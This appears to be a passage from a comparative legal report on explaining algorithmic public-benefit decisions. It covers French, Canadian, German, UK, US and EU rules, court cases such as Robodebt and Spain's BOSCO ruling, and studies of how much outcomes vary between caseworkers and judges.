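A 2016 French statute on digital government added Article L311-3-1 to the code governing relations between the public and the administration (CRPA). The article applies specifically to public authorities. If an authority bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing, it must tell the person so in the decision. The person can then ask for the rules that define the processing and the main features of how the authority applied it.

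A 2017 decree requires the authority to explain four things in an intelligible form: how much the processing contributed to the decision and in what way; which data it used and where they came from; the parameters and, where appropriate, their weights as applied to the person's situation; and the operations the system carried out. The authority may withhold secrets protected by law.

The French duty goes beyond the GDPR because it applies to any individual decision based on an algorithm, so an authority cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision. It also covers ordinary fixed-rule software. Under a separate general duty, French authorities must state the legal and factual grounds for many unfavourable decisions, including refusals of benefits that anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to. In France, Parent A could compare the legal explanation in the letter with the causal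 explanation obtained on request, and would have good grounds for a challenge if they did not match.

Stricter rules apply to fully automated decisions. Since July 2020, such a decision has been void if it does not mention the algorithm. The authority must also have enough control over the system and its later changes to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, examined these rules in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018 and concluded that an authority may not rely exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

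This is narrower than a ban on machine learning, though commentators often describe it as one. A model does not revise its own rules if engineers train it on past cases, fix its weights and have the authority approve each new version. Such a model might still fail the separate requirement of a detailed explanation. A logistic regression with twelve inputs could probably pass. It would be much harder for a large neural network to pass, because the authority would have to show that its explanation describes how the system actually operated in the person's case.

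The Council was also stricter about secrecy than the CJEU later was. If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision solely on that algorithm. It must buy a different system or have a person decide. The CJEU instead asks a court to decide how much of the secret the person affected may see.

Canada's federal government uses an internal policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. It applies to systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them. Departments complete a published questionnaire to assign each system one of four impact levels. At the lowest level, a general explanation of common results can be enough. At the highest levels, the department must provide an explanation with each refusal, and a person must make the final decision.

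Amendments in 2023 specified that an explanation should cover the system's role, the data and their sources, the criteria and operations applied to them, the output and how to interpret it, and a justification of the decision with the principal factors that led to it. The justification is close to the reasons expected of an official under *Vavilov*, and the other items describe the machine. The Directive therefore combines the legal and causal explanations in one document, whereas French applicants have to assemble them from two.

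The Directive's weakness is enforcement. It instructs federal departments but does not give applicants rights as a statute would. It does not bind provinces or municipalities, which decide many of the benefits that families like Parent A's depend on. A Canadian judge reviewing a refusal would start from the common law duty of fairness and *Vavilov*, and might treat a breach of the Directive as a sign that something went wrong.

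### Where a machine lowers the duty

Germany has the clearest example of a rule that reduces the duty to give reasons. Section 39(2) no. 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act lifts the duty when an authority issues many similar decisions or uses automatic equipment to issue them, provided the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. The provision dates from the 1970s, when computers could print thousands of notices but could not easily write an individual paragraph for each one, as language models now can.

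The exception is narrow because both conditions have to hold. A notice that raises everybody's pension by the same percentage may need no reasons, but the refusal of a claim because a child's illness is not "serious" clearly needs them. German social law has the same exception but requires written reasons if the person asks for them within a year, which makes it closer to a delay than an exemption. If the decision is fully automated, Article 15 of the GDPR also applies, so a person in Germany might have a stronger right to an explanation of the program than to an initial statement of reasons.

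German law also limits which decisions a machine may take alone. Under section 35a of the same Act, an authority may fully automate a decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The decisions that are hardest to explain therefore stay with officials. Social law is less strict and allows full automation when there is no reason for an official to handle the case.

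The United Kingdom has relaxed the rule it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit fully automated decisions but keep stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026, requires safeguards for significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. People affected by such a decision must receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

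Article 22C requires "information", which is a weaker word than "reasons". A notice saying only that a computer had refused the claim and giving a telephone number would be a poor safeguard, but the article does not specify how much more the authority must say. British judges may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet* when they interpret the right of access, but they do not have to follow it. The article could still add something for people in England, because an applicant refused by a machine has a statutory right to information about the decision, while someone refused by an official might have to show that fairness requires an explanation.

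American federal guidance emphasizes appeals more than explanations. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It applies to "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the people who operate them, and give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that required agencies to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them and encouraged agencies to explain those decisions. The new minimum practices include neither notice nor explanation. Agencies still have their ordinary duty to state their grounds briefly, so a person refused with the help of AI is owed roughly the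 same reasons an official would have given without it.

Colorado's legislature included a fuller duty in its original AI Act of 2024 and took up the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189. Under the 2024 Act, after an adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor, the organisation using the system had to state the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system had contributed, and the type and sources of the data. The Act covered decisions about essential government services, but it placed the duty on persons "doing business" in the state, a phrase that suits a lender much better than a county benefits office.

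### The AI Act's postponed right

The EU's newest right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, is designed for cases that the GDPR misses. It lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to reach a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the system is listed in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

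The right applies when a decision is based on the system's output, even if a caseworker is involved. It adds an explanation of the system's role to what human officials already owe. The "main elements" of the decision are roughly what a Danish letter already contains, and Parent A would receive those without asking.

Article 86 has several limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In practice, the GDPR will probably govern fully automated decisions and Article 86 most of the assisted ones. National or EU legislation can create exceptions. A traditional fixed-rule program probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A provider may also show that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs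 only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which amended the Act's dates in Article 113. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, but it did not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had appeared by then.

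Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. Article 6, the rule that makes an Annex III system "high-risk", has been postponed. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation to the member states about the proposal, acknowledged that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 may be in force without having any practical effect. The adopted regulation changed how the new dates work but kept the feature this reasoning depends on.

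Parent A's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. But the annex describes its contents as high-risk systems referred to in Article 6(2), so the argument depends on the postponed rule. A court might still prefer a reading that gives people a usable right, though the Commission's interpretation fits the text better.

Many public authorities may have even longer. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design is significantly changed. The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030, a date also given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the cut-off for existing systems used to be 2 August 2026.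 Legislators tied it to the postponed rules, which gave authorities sixteen more months to bring systems into use under the exemption. A municipality that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would apparently not have to answer requests under Article 86 until August 2030.

| Rule | Trigger | What must be explained | Compared with the human duty |
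|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decision, including a score on which someone else draws strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied, on request | More on causes, but no legal justification |
| France, CRPA L311-3-1 | Individual decision based on an algorithm | The system's contribution, data, parameters and operations, on request | More |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal system that makes or supports a decision | The system's role, data, criteria and output, and a justification | More, but by internal policy |
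| Germany, section 39(2) no. 3 | Decision issued with automatic equipment | Nothing, if the case does not call for reasons | Less |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | More where no duty to give reasons exists, otherwise possibly less |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for a significant decision | No added explanation; human review and appeal | About equal |
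| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the decision's main elements, on request | More on the system's role, otherwise about equal; probably no effect before December 2027 |

### What an official's signature changes

Suppose the municipality scores every claim for lost earnings, and Parent A's score is low. If the system sends the refusal automatically, the GDPR right to an explanation applies. If a caseworker only glances at the score before signing the refusal, and handles nearly every low score this way, the right should still apply, because the human involvement is a formality. If the caseworker reads the medical file, gives the score real weight and then refuses, Article 15(1)(h) very likely gives Parent A no right to an explanation of the model, even though the score may have determined the outcome of a close case.

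*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* illustrates the gap with a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The GDPR's provision on automated decisions does not apply if the employee does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. The paper finds the wording of the modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, more generous. The treaty gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them, even if the decision is not fully automated.

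The threshold has a rationale. When an official has really considered the case, somebody can give reasons and answer for them, and the ordinary duty applies in full. In Denmark, a truthful statement of reasons should mention the score if it significantly influenced the decision. But the official can usually report only that the score was low, and the ordinary duty does not clearly oblige them to find out why. Whether officials must look into the tools they use is a separate question, which concerns how much their approval of a decision should count.

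The threshold also gives authorities a reason to add a person for the wrong purpose, because having a caseworker confirm each refusal may cost less than explaining the model. An applicant cannot tell from the letter how much the caseworker contributed. After *SCHUFA*, the best evidence would be the authority's statistics on how often caseworkers depart from the score. A caseworker who does so in one case out of five hundred is probably not deciding much. Parent A does not have those statistics. A data protection authority could demand them, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem.

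French law avoids this difficulty by requiring authorities to mention the algorithm in the decision whether or not an official took part. The AI Act contains a similar duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, but that duty has been postponed. So has the duty on providers to supply instructions and technical information, which *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* suggests an authority could use to build its explanation. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a Danish applicant whose caseworker consulted a model may therefore have no reason to suspect that one was used.

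## How have courts judged decisions that rested on an algorithm?

Courts decided the leading cases mostly under law that is older than the software. Claimants relied on the right to a fair hearing, the duty to give reasons, the requirement that decisions rest on evidence, and freedom of information law. Few needed legislation specific to automated decisions. The systems were also simple by current standards. Several used fixed rules or ordinary statistics, and the one that did the most damage divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

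### Dutch and Italian courts

Dutch authorities used the program AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a farm would deposit on protected nature sites, and relied on the result when granting permits. Environmental groups challenged several permits but could not check the calculations. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, warned that such a program can be a black box to people who want to contest a decision, which puts them at a disadvantage against the authority in court. It held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. It did not order the release of source code. The court did not yet rule on the permits because it had questions for the Court of Justice of the European Union about the nitrogen programme as a whole.

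The Dutch Supreme Court, which hears tax cases, applied the same reasoning in August 2018 to a dispute about a municipality's valuation of a house. If a decision is wholly or partly automated and the person affected wants to check it, the authority must open its choices, data and assumptions to inspection. According to Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Dutch authorities must also disclose the personal inputs that the algorithm processed. Because the ruling covers partly automated decisions, an authority cannot avoid it by having an official sign the decision, as it often can with the GDPR's rules. The ruling also requires more disclosure about a program than about a caseworker, who never has to publish the general assumptions they bring to every file. The Danish homeowner who could not find out the source of the 0.84 figure for the plot's shape would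 have a good case in the Netherlands.

The leading Italian cases came from teachers. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country, and some ended up far from home or in a type of school where they had never taught. In decision 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State did not object to automation itself. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (Iorio, 2026) notes that the judges thought it could support good administration by making it more efficient. But they treated the algorithm as a legal rule written in mathematical form. The ministry had to be able to translate it into ordinary legal terms and explain who had written it, what priorities it followed and which data it used, and a judge had to be able to review all of this. The court held that the procedure was unlawful simply because nobody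 could work out how the program had distributed the posts.

In decision 8472 of December 2019, on another dispute over teachers' posts, the court drew three principles from European data protection law. People must be able to find out that an algorithm is involved and understand its logic, a human must be able to check and overrule it, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court added that a supplier's wish for confidentiality could not override the first principle. It also saw no reason to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions, whereas German law forbids authorities to automate those fully.

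An earlier Italian ruling went further on access. In 2017 an administrative court in Rome let a teachers' union see the source code of a program for transferring teachers, after the ministry had offered only a description of how the program worked. Ferrari Zumbini explains that Italian courts classify algorithms as administrative acts or documents, so the general law on access to official files applies to them.

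### Due process in the United States

American claimants have relied mainly on due process, which requires notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes away a benefit or job that someone has a legal claim to. Idaho used a statistical formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Many learned that their budgets had fallen but not why, and the state at first called the formula a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts until the state sent proper notices.

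The claimants' lawyers obtained the formula during the litigation, and their experts found that the state had built it on poor data after discarding about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and that participants had no fair way to contest them. Better letters could not have solved this problem, because even an accurate explanation would have described a formula that did not work.

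Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's statistical model, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The company kept its code secret even from the district, so neither the teachers nor their employer could verify a score. The district admitted that it could not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because a new calculation would change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a federal judge rejected several of the teachers' claims but allowed the one about fair procedure to go to trial.

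The judge thought that when a public employer bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that nobody can check, the proper remedy is to overturn the employer's policy, not to make the company reveal its trade secrets. The case settled before trial later that year, and the district agreed to stop using scores to dismiss teachers for as long as the teachers could not verify the scores.

The Arkansas Supreme Court decided *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) on different grounds from these cases, although commentators often group them together. Nurses had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. The state replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and the claimants lost an average of about 43 per cent of their care. The state's rule-making law required it to consult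 the public on the change, but the consultation did not mention the algorithm. The court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the algorithm.

*Ledgerwood* does not address what an individual letter must contain, but it identifies a matter that individual reasons tend to miss, the design of the algorithm itself. When nurses decided a person's hours, the reasons lay in that person's file, but under the algorithm they lay mostly in the design of the groups. Ferrari Zumbini describes this as exercising discretion in advance, through the algorithm's design. Officials are ordinarily made to justify a general choice of that kind through a rule-making procedure.

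### Where the software made no difference

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter offering to settle his debt if he paid about A$839,000, inclusive of interest, by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. A computer had produced the letter from details an official typed into a template, but the official had never decided to waive the interest. The Federal Court held by two to one that there was no decision to enforce, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it.

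Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must adapt to technology and that people must be able to rely on what an authority tells them in writing. The dissent is more convincing as a general rule. If a decision always requires a mental process, a fully automated refusal might not be a decision, and Parent A would have nothing to challenge and nobody to ask for reasons. Some Australian statutes, including social security law, avoid this result by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own.

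Conticelli discusses a similar problem in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, using a hypothetical based on a real Dutch case. A restaurant owner applies online for pandemic aid. The platform displays a page saying that she does not qualify, gives no reasons and prevents her from correcting the form. When she asks the responsible office, officials tell her that the page was a formal refusal. Legal experts from different countries disagreed about how to classify the page, but Conticelli concludes that a court or a higher authority could probably review any rejection issued without reasons or a hearing. The CJEU took a similarly practical view of the credit score in *SCHUFA*.

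Canada's Federal Court has treated software as largely irrelevant when an official makes the final decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who was refused a work permit to start a business objected that the immigration department had used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool for processing applications. The judge found that a visa officer had made the decision and that any software had only assembled information for it. The judge therefore applied the usual *Vavilov* test of whether the decision was reasonable in light of the reasons and the record, and upheld the refusal.

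This approach has the merit of holding the officer to the ordinary standard, but it depends on the record showing what the software contributed. If a tool leaves a document out of its summary or marks an application as doubtful, the officer's reasons can still be reasonable, and the judge may never learn what the tool did.

### Spain's order to hand over the code

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that decides who receives an electricity discount intended for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. Spain's Supreme Court noted in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) that a red flag normally comes without reasons. Withholding the reasons from the company may be sensible, because it has no need to know an applicant's private circumstances, but the government had given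 applicants no other way to find them out.

Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, asked for the program's source code in 2018. According to FSFE (2026), a European association for free software, Civio wanted to check the stories of rejected applicants and look for other faults. Civio told the court that it had found widows who had been wrongly refused, and that the program required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not require. The transparency authority gave Civio the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two lower courts agreed.

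The Supreme Court reversed them in September 2025. It decided the case under freedom of information law, so it did not have to rule on any individual refusal, but it linked disclosure of the code to the duty to give reasons. It said that this duty also applies to automated acts, and that the reasons for BOSCO's decisions are in the parameters written into its code. A description of how the program is supposed to work was not enough, because only the code would show whether the program followed the law.

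The government had argued that disclosure would infringe its intellectual property and help hackers. The court gave the intellectual property argument little weight because the state had written BOSCO to perform a public task and was not competing in a market. It rejected the hacking argument because disclosure makes any program somewhat more vulnerable, so accepting that argument in general would end all access to code. Outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses early enough to fix them. The judges suggested that conditions such as a duty of confidentiality could limit the remaining risk of misuse.

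The order suits a program like BOSCO, which applies fixed rules, because anyone who can read the code can compare each condition with the statute. A neural network's code would reveal far less. It mostly describes how to carry out the arithmetic, while the result depends on learned weights that don't correspond to any statute.

Disclosure was also slow, and it did not directly help anyone who had been refused. A widow who saw only a red flag would still have to complain to a consumer office without knowing what had gone wrong. Civio reported that it still did not have the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after its first request. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, writes that Civio is preparing new requests based on the judgment, including for algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

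### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more harm than any of these systems, though its calculation was very simple. From 2015 the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight, and invited them to disprove any difference. If they failed, the agency demanded repayment.

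Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half while truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the thirteen fortnights on benefits. The method works only for people with steady earnings, which people who move on and off benefits often do not have.

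In the early version of the scheme, the first letter told people that the tax office's information differed from what they had reported and asked them to confirm or update their income online. It did not make clear that the agency would average the annual figure if they did not supply fortnightly figures. Someone could confirm a correct annual total without realising that this could produce a debt. People had to find payslips going back as far as 2010. A critic quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, observed that the scheme moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient.

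Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) recounts that the agency sent its letters to Deanna Amato's old address, added a penalty when she did not reply, and seized her tax refund before she knew about the alleged debt of A$2,754. Her lawyers argued that the agency had ignored the fortnightly income she had reported and had never asked her employer for records. The government conceded the case in November 2019. In its order, quoted by The Canberra Times, the Federal Court said there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the court also called the conclusion that she owed money "irrational" in the legal sense.

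Amato won on a basic rule about evidence, without needing access to any code. A few months later, a court in The Hague struck down SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, for violating human rights. Amato could not have used that argument. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, point out that Australia has no federal charter of human rights, so people there must rely on ordinary administrative law.

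A class action for other recipients ended in a settlement in June 2021. *Robodebt failures 'should have been obvious' to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021) reports the judge's finding that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. According to *Accountability and justice*, the government pursued roughly 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Clayton Utz's *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* puts the class at about 648,000 members, including people whose debts did not rest on averaging. The government had already promised to refund the money it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. Under the settlement it paid a further A$112 million, including legal costs, and accepted a declaration that debts based solely on averaging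 were invalid.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, then found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it.

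The new evidence reopened the litigation. In June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The amended claims included misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government had agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

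### Would ordinary reasons have exposed the fault?

Australian law already required reasons for these debts. The Social Security Act obliged the agency to state in a debt notice why the debt had arisen and to explain the circumstances briefly. An honest notice to someone in Amato's position would have read something like this:

> You owe A$2,754. You reported your income to us every fortnight, and we have no evidence that any of those reports was wrong. The tax office told us what you earned in the whole year, and we have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight.

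The notice would accurately state the reasons for the decision, but those reasons would not be legally sufficient, because an annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Most people could see this problem, and a lawyer would see it at once. Robodebt recipients did not need a special right to an explanation of algorithms, because if officials had properly performed the ordinary duty to give reasons, every recipient would have had the argument that eventually won.

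Stopping the scheme was harder than exposing it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the first tier of the administrative tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed, but they were not published, and the department kept averaging for everyone else. Better notices would have led to more appeals, and perhaps to an earlier test case in a court whose rulings the government could not ignore. But officials who had set aside their own lawyers' advice might also have tolerated many lost appeals.

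The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations on both problems. It recommended that departments explain in plain language on their websites how automated decisions work, offer a clear route to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also called for a body to audit automated systems, a procedure for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and publication of those decisions. The measures on tribunal decisions are less ambitious than algorithmic transparency, but they more directly address the reason Robodebt lasted four years.

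### Access and remedies

| Case | Main legal ground | Access to the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERIUS, Netherlands | Equal footing in court | Choices, data and assumptions | Duty to publish them |
| House valuation, Netherlands | Equal footing in court | Choices, data and assumptions | Duty to let the person check them |
| Teachers' posts, Italy | Transparency and full judicial review | Logic, priorities and data | Procedure unlawful |
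| *K.W.*, Idaho | Due process | Formula, obtained during the case | Cuts blocked, formula held arbitrary |
| Houston teachers | Due process | None ordered | Settlement limiting use of the scores |
| *Ledgerwood*, Arkansas | Rule-making procedure | None ordered | Algorithm blocked |
| *Pintarich*, Australia | No decision existed | None | Taxpayer lost |
| *Haghshenas*, Canada | Ordinary reasonableness review | None | Refusal upheld |
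| BOSCO, Spain | Freedom of information | Source code | Order to hand it over |
| Amato, Australia | No evidence for the debt | None needed | Debt unlawful |

Courts tended to require access when nobody could work out from the decision and the file how the authority had reached the result. When the file showed the fault, as in Amato's case, ordinary law was enough. Even when judges required access, they rarely asked for source code. The Dutch formula of choices, data and assumptions is probably more useful to most claimants than source code, because an expert can test an assumption without reading the program and because the formula applies to statistical models as well as fixed rules.

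Those who obtained access were usually organisations or groups backed by lawyers and experts. Parent A could ask a Dutch municipality for the assumptions in its model but would struggle to find a flaw like the one in Idaho's data. The Houston judge favoured a remedy under which an authority that cannot make its system checkable must stop using it for the decisions in question. This has an advantage for individuals because it does not depend on anyone understanding the model. France's Constitutional Council took much the same position on secret algorithms in fully automated decisions.

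Automation also weakens remand, the usual remedy for inadequate reasons, in which a court sends a decision back to the authority to be taken again. Remand is useful because an official might decide differently the second time. A program with fixed rules will return the same answer given the same data, so sending Parent A's case back achieves nothing unless a person takes over or somebody changes the program. If the authority corrects only Parent A's result, the same error remains in everyone else's. The orders in Idaho and Arkansas stopped a practice for whole groups of people, and the Robodebt class action also provided a group remedy, though after the event. The earlier tribunal rulings against averaging had each corrected a single debt.

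## Do officials' stated reasons show how they decided?

When a court sends a case back to an authority, it expects that an official might decide the same file differently. Research on caseworkers supports this, sometimes to an uncomfortable degree. It also casts doubt on the letters they write, because if the result depended partly on who handled the file, a letter that discusses only the applicant's evidence leaves out part of the cause. Researchers have investigated this gap between stated reasons and actual causes by comparing officials' records, watching them work and running experiments that controlled what could influence a decision.

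### Does it matter who decides?

Suppose a municipality randomly assigns claims for lost earnings to two caseworkers. Each decides 200 in a year, and one approves 120 while the other approves 80. One might by chance get a few more claims involving seriously ill children, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 40. At least about one applicant in five would have received a different answer from the other caseworker. Nobody could discover this from the letters, because Parent A's refusal would discuss the same night attacks and hospital notes as an approval from the other caseworker.

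In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) applied this logic to asylum in the United States. They analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers on applicants from eleven countries, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges, who hear most of the claims that officers do not grant. The asylum offices assigned cases to officers at random. The courts mostly used an automated system to assign cases, except for a few special types of case and cases that returned to the court.

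In one regional office, the share of Indian cases granted ranged from 3 to 88 per cent among officers who had each decided at least 50. In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another in the same building. Nationality and location cannot explain these gaps, because each comparison covers applicants of one nationality in one place. Judges in Atlanta granted 7 per cent of Chinese claims and judges in Orlando granted 76 per cent, but gaps between cities are weaker evidence because people with different histories may settle in different places.

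Variation on this scale is not inevitable. In another regional office, where officers granted 72 per cent of Ethiopian claims on average, no officer's rate differed from that average by more than half. Elsewhere, large differences persisted even though a supervisor reviewed every asylum officer's decision before the office released it. A supervisor reading one file at a time can find acceptable reasons in each without noticing that one officer grants almost no Indian claims while a colleague grants nearly all. Among the immigration judges, grant rates also differed with the judge's gender and previous employment, which no judge would give as a reason for a decision.

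The differences have lasted. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), published by a nonprofit that analyses American government data, compares judges over the six years to August 2025. One San Francisco judge granted asylum in 97.1 per cent of cases and another in 4.8 per cent. In New York the extremes were 92.4 and 2.6 per cent. These rates are not adjusted for differences between cases, and some of the spread reflects applicants' nationality, legal representation and detention.

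Individual judges change over time too. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), judges denied 94 per cent of asylum cases in June 2026. The government had replaced many of the judges, but TRAC also followed 130 who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. New policies and a different mix of applicants may explain much of this. Still, a judge who refuses a claim in 2026 writes about that applicant's evidence, and the applicant cannot tell whether the same judge would have accepted the claim five years earlier.

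Disability benefits provide cleaner evidence, because economists could follow far more applicants and test how offices assigned them to examiners. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2012), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, studied about 2.1 million American claims from 2005 and 2006, decided by roughly 8,700 examiners. In most offices a computer gave each new claim to the next available examiner. The economists took into account exceptions for groups such as the terminally ill.

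For each applicant, the researchers calculated the share of other applicants' claims that the examiner approved. If an examiner approved 100 of 250 claims, including the applicant's own, the figure for that applicant was 99 out of 249. They left out the applicant's claim because its strength would otherwise affect the measure of the examiner's generosity. They then tested whether the figure predicted the applicant's result.

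The choice of examiner affected who eventually received benefits, even though refused applicants could appeal or apply again. An examiner whose approval rate was ten percentage points higher raised an applicant's chance of eventually receiving benefits by 2.3 points. Extended over the whole range, from an examiner who approves nobody to one who approves everybody, the estimate implies that the final outcome depended on the examiner for 23 per cent of applicants. For the initial decision, the figure was 60 per cent. But most examiners were close to their office's average, so sending every applicant to an average examiner would have changed only about 2 per cent of final outcomes.

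Applicants refused disability insurance can appeal to an administrative law judge. *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2012) examines 1,779,825 of these cases, which offices assigned to 1,497 judges in the 1990s. Each office gave its oldest waiting case to the judge who had most recently finished one. To check that this was effectively random, French and Song tested whether applicants' characteristics, such as age, health and past earnings, predicted how lenient their judge would be. These characteristics explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in whether judges approved a claim, but only 0.02 per cent of the variation in judges' leniency, so lenient judges were not simply receiving sicker people. Being assigned a judge ten percentage points more lenient than colleagues raised an applicant's chance of having benefits three years later by about 7.6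 percentage points.

Officials have differed like this for a long time. Taylor's reply to the asylum study, *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, has "déjà vu" in its subtitle. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite figures that Robert Dixon published in 1972 on 252 officials who heard disability appeals. Nineteen of them overturned between 66 and 80 per cent of refusals, and 26 overturned between 21 and 30 per cent.

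### Can a sincere letter still mislead?

None of these figures proves that a particular decision was wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge far from the average may be the one deciding fairly. Maestas and colleagues conclude only that at least one examiner in the same office would have decided differently. When the law uses a term like "well-founded fear" or "serious", two officials can disagree and both act lawfully. The disability figures are consistent with this, since the examiner's identity mattered for 32 per cent of applicants with mental disorders, compared with 16 per cent of those with conditions such as back pain. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who assessed the policy implications of the asylum findings, thought some inconsistency might have to be tolerated.

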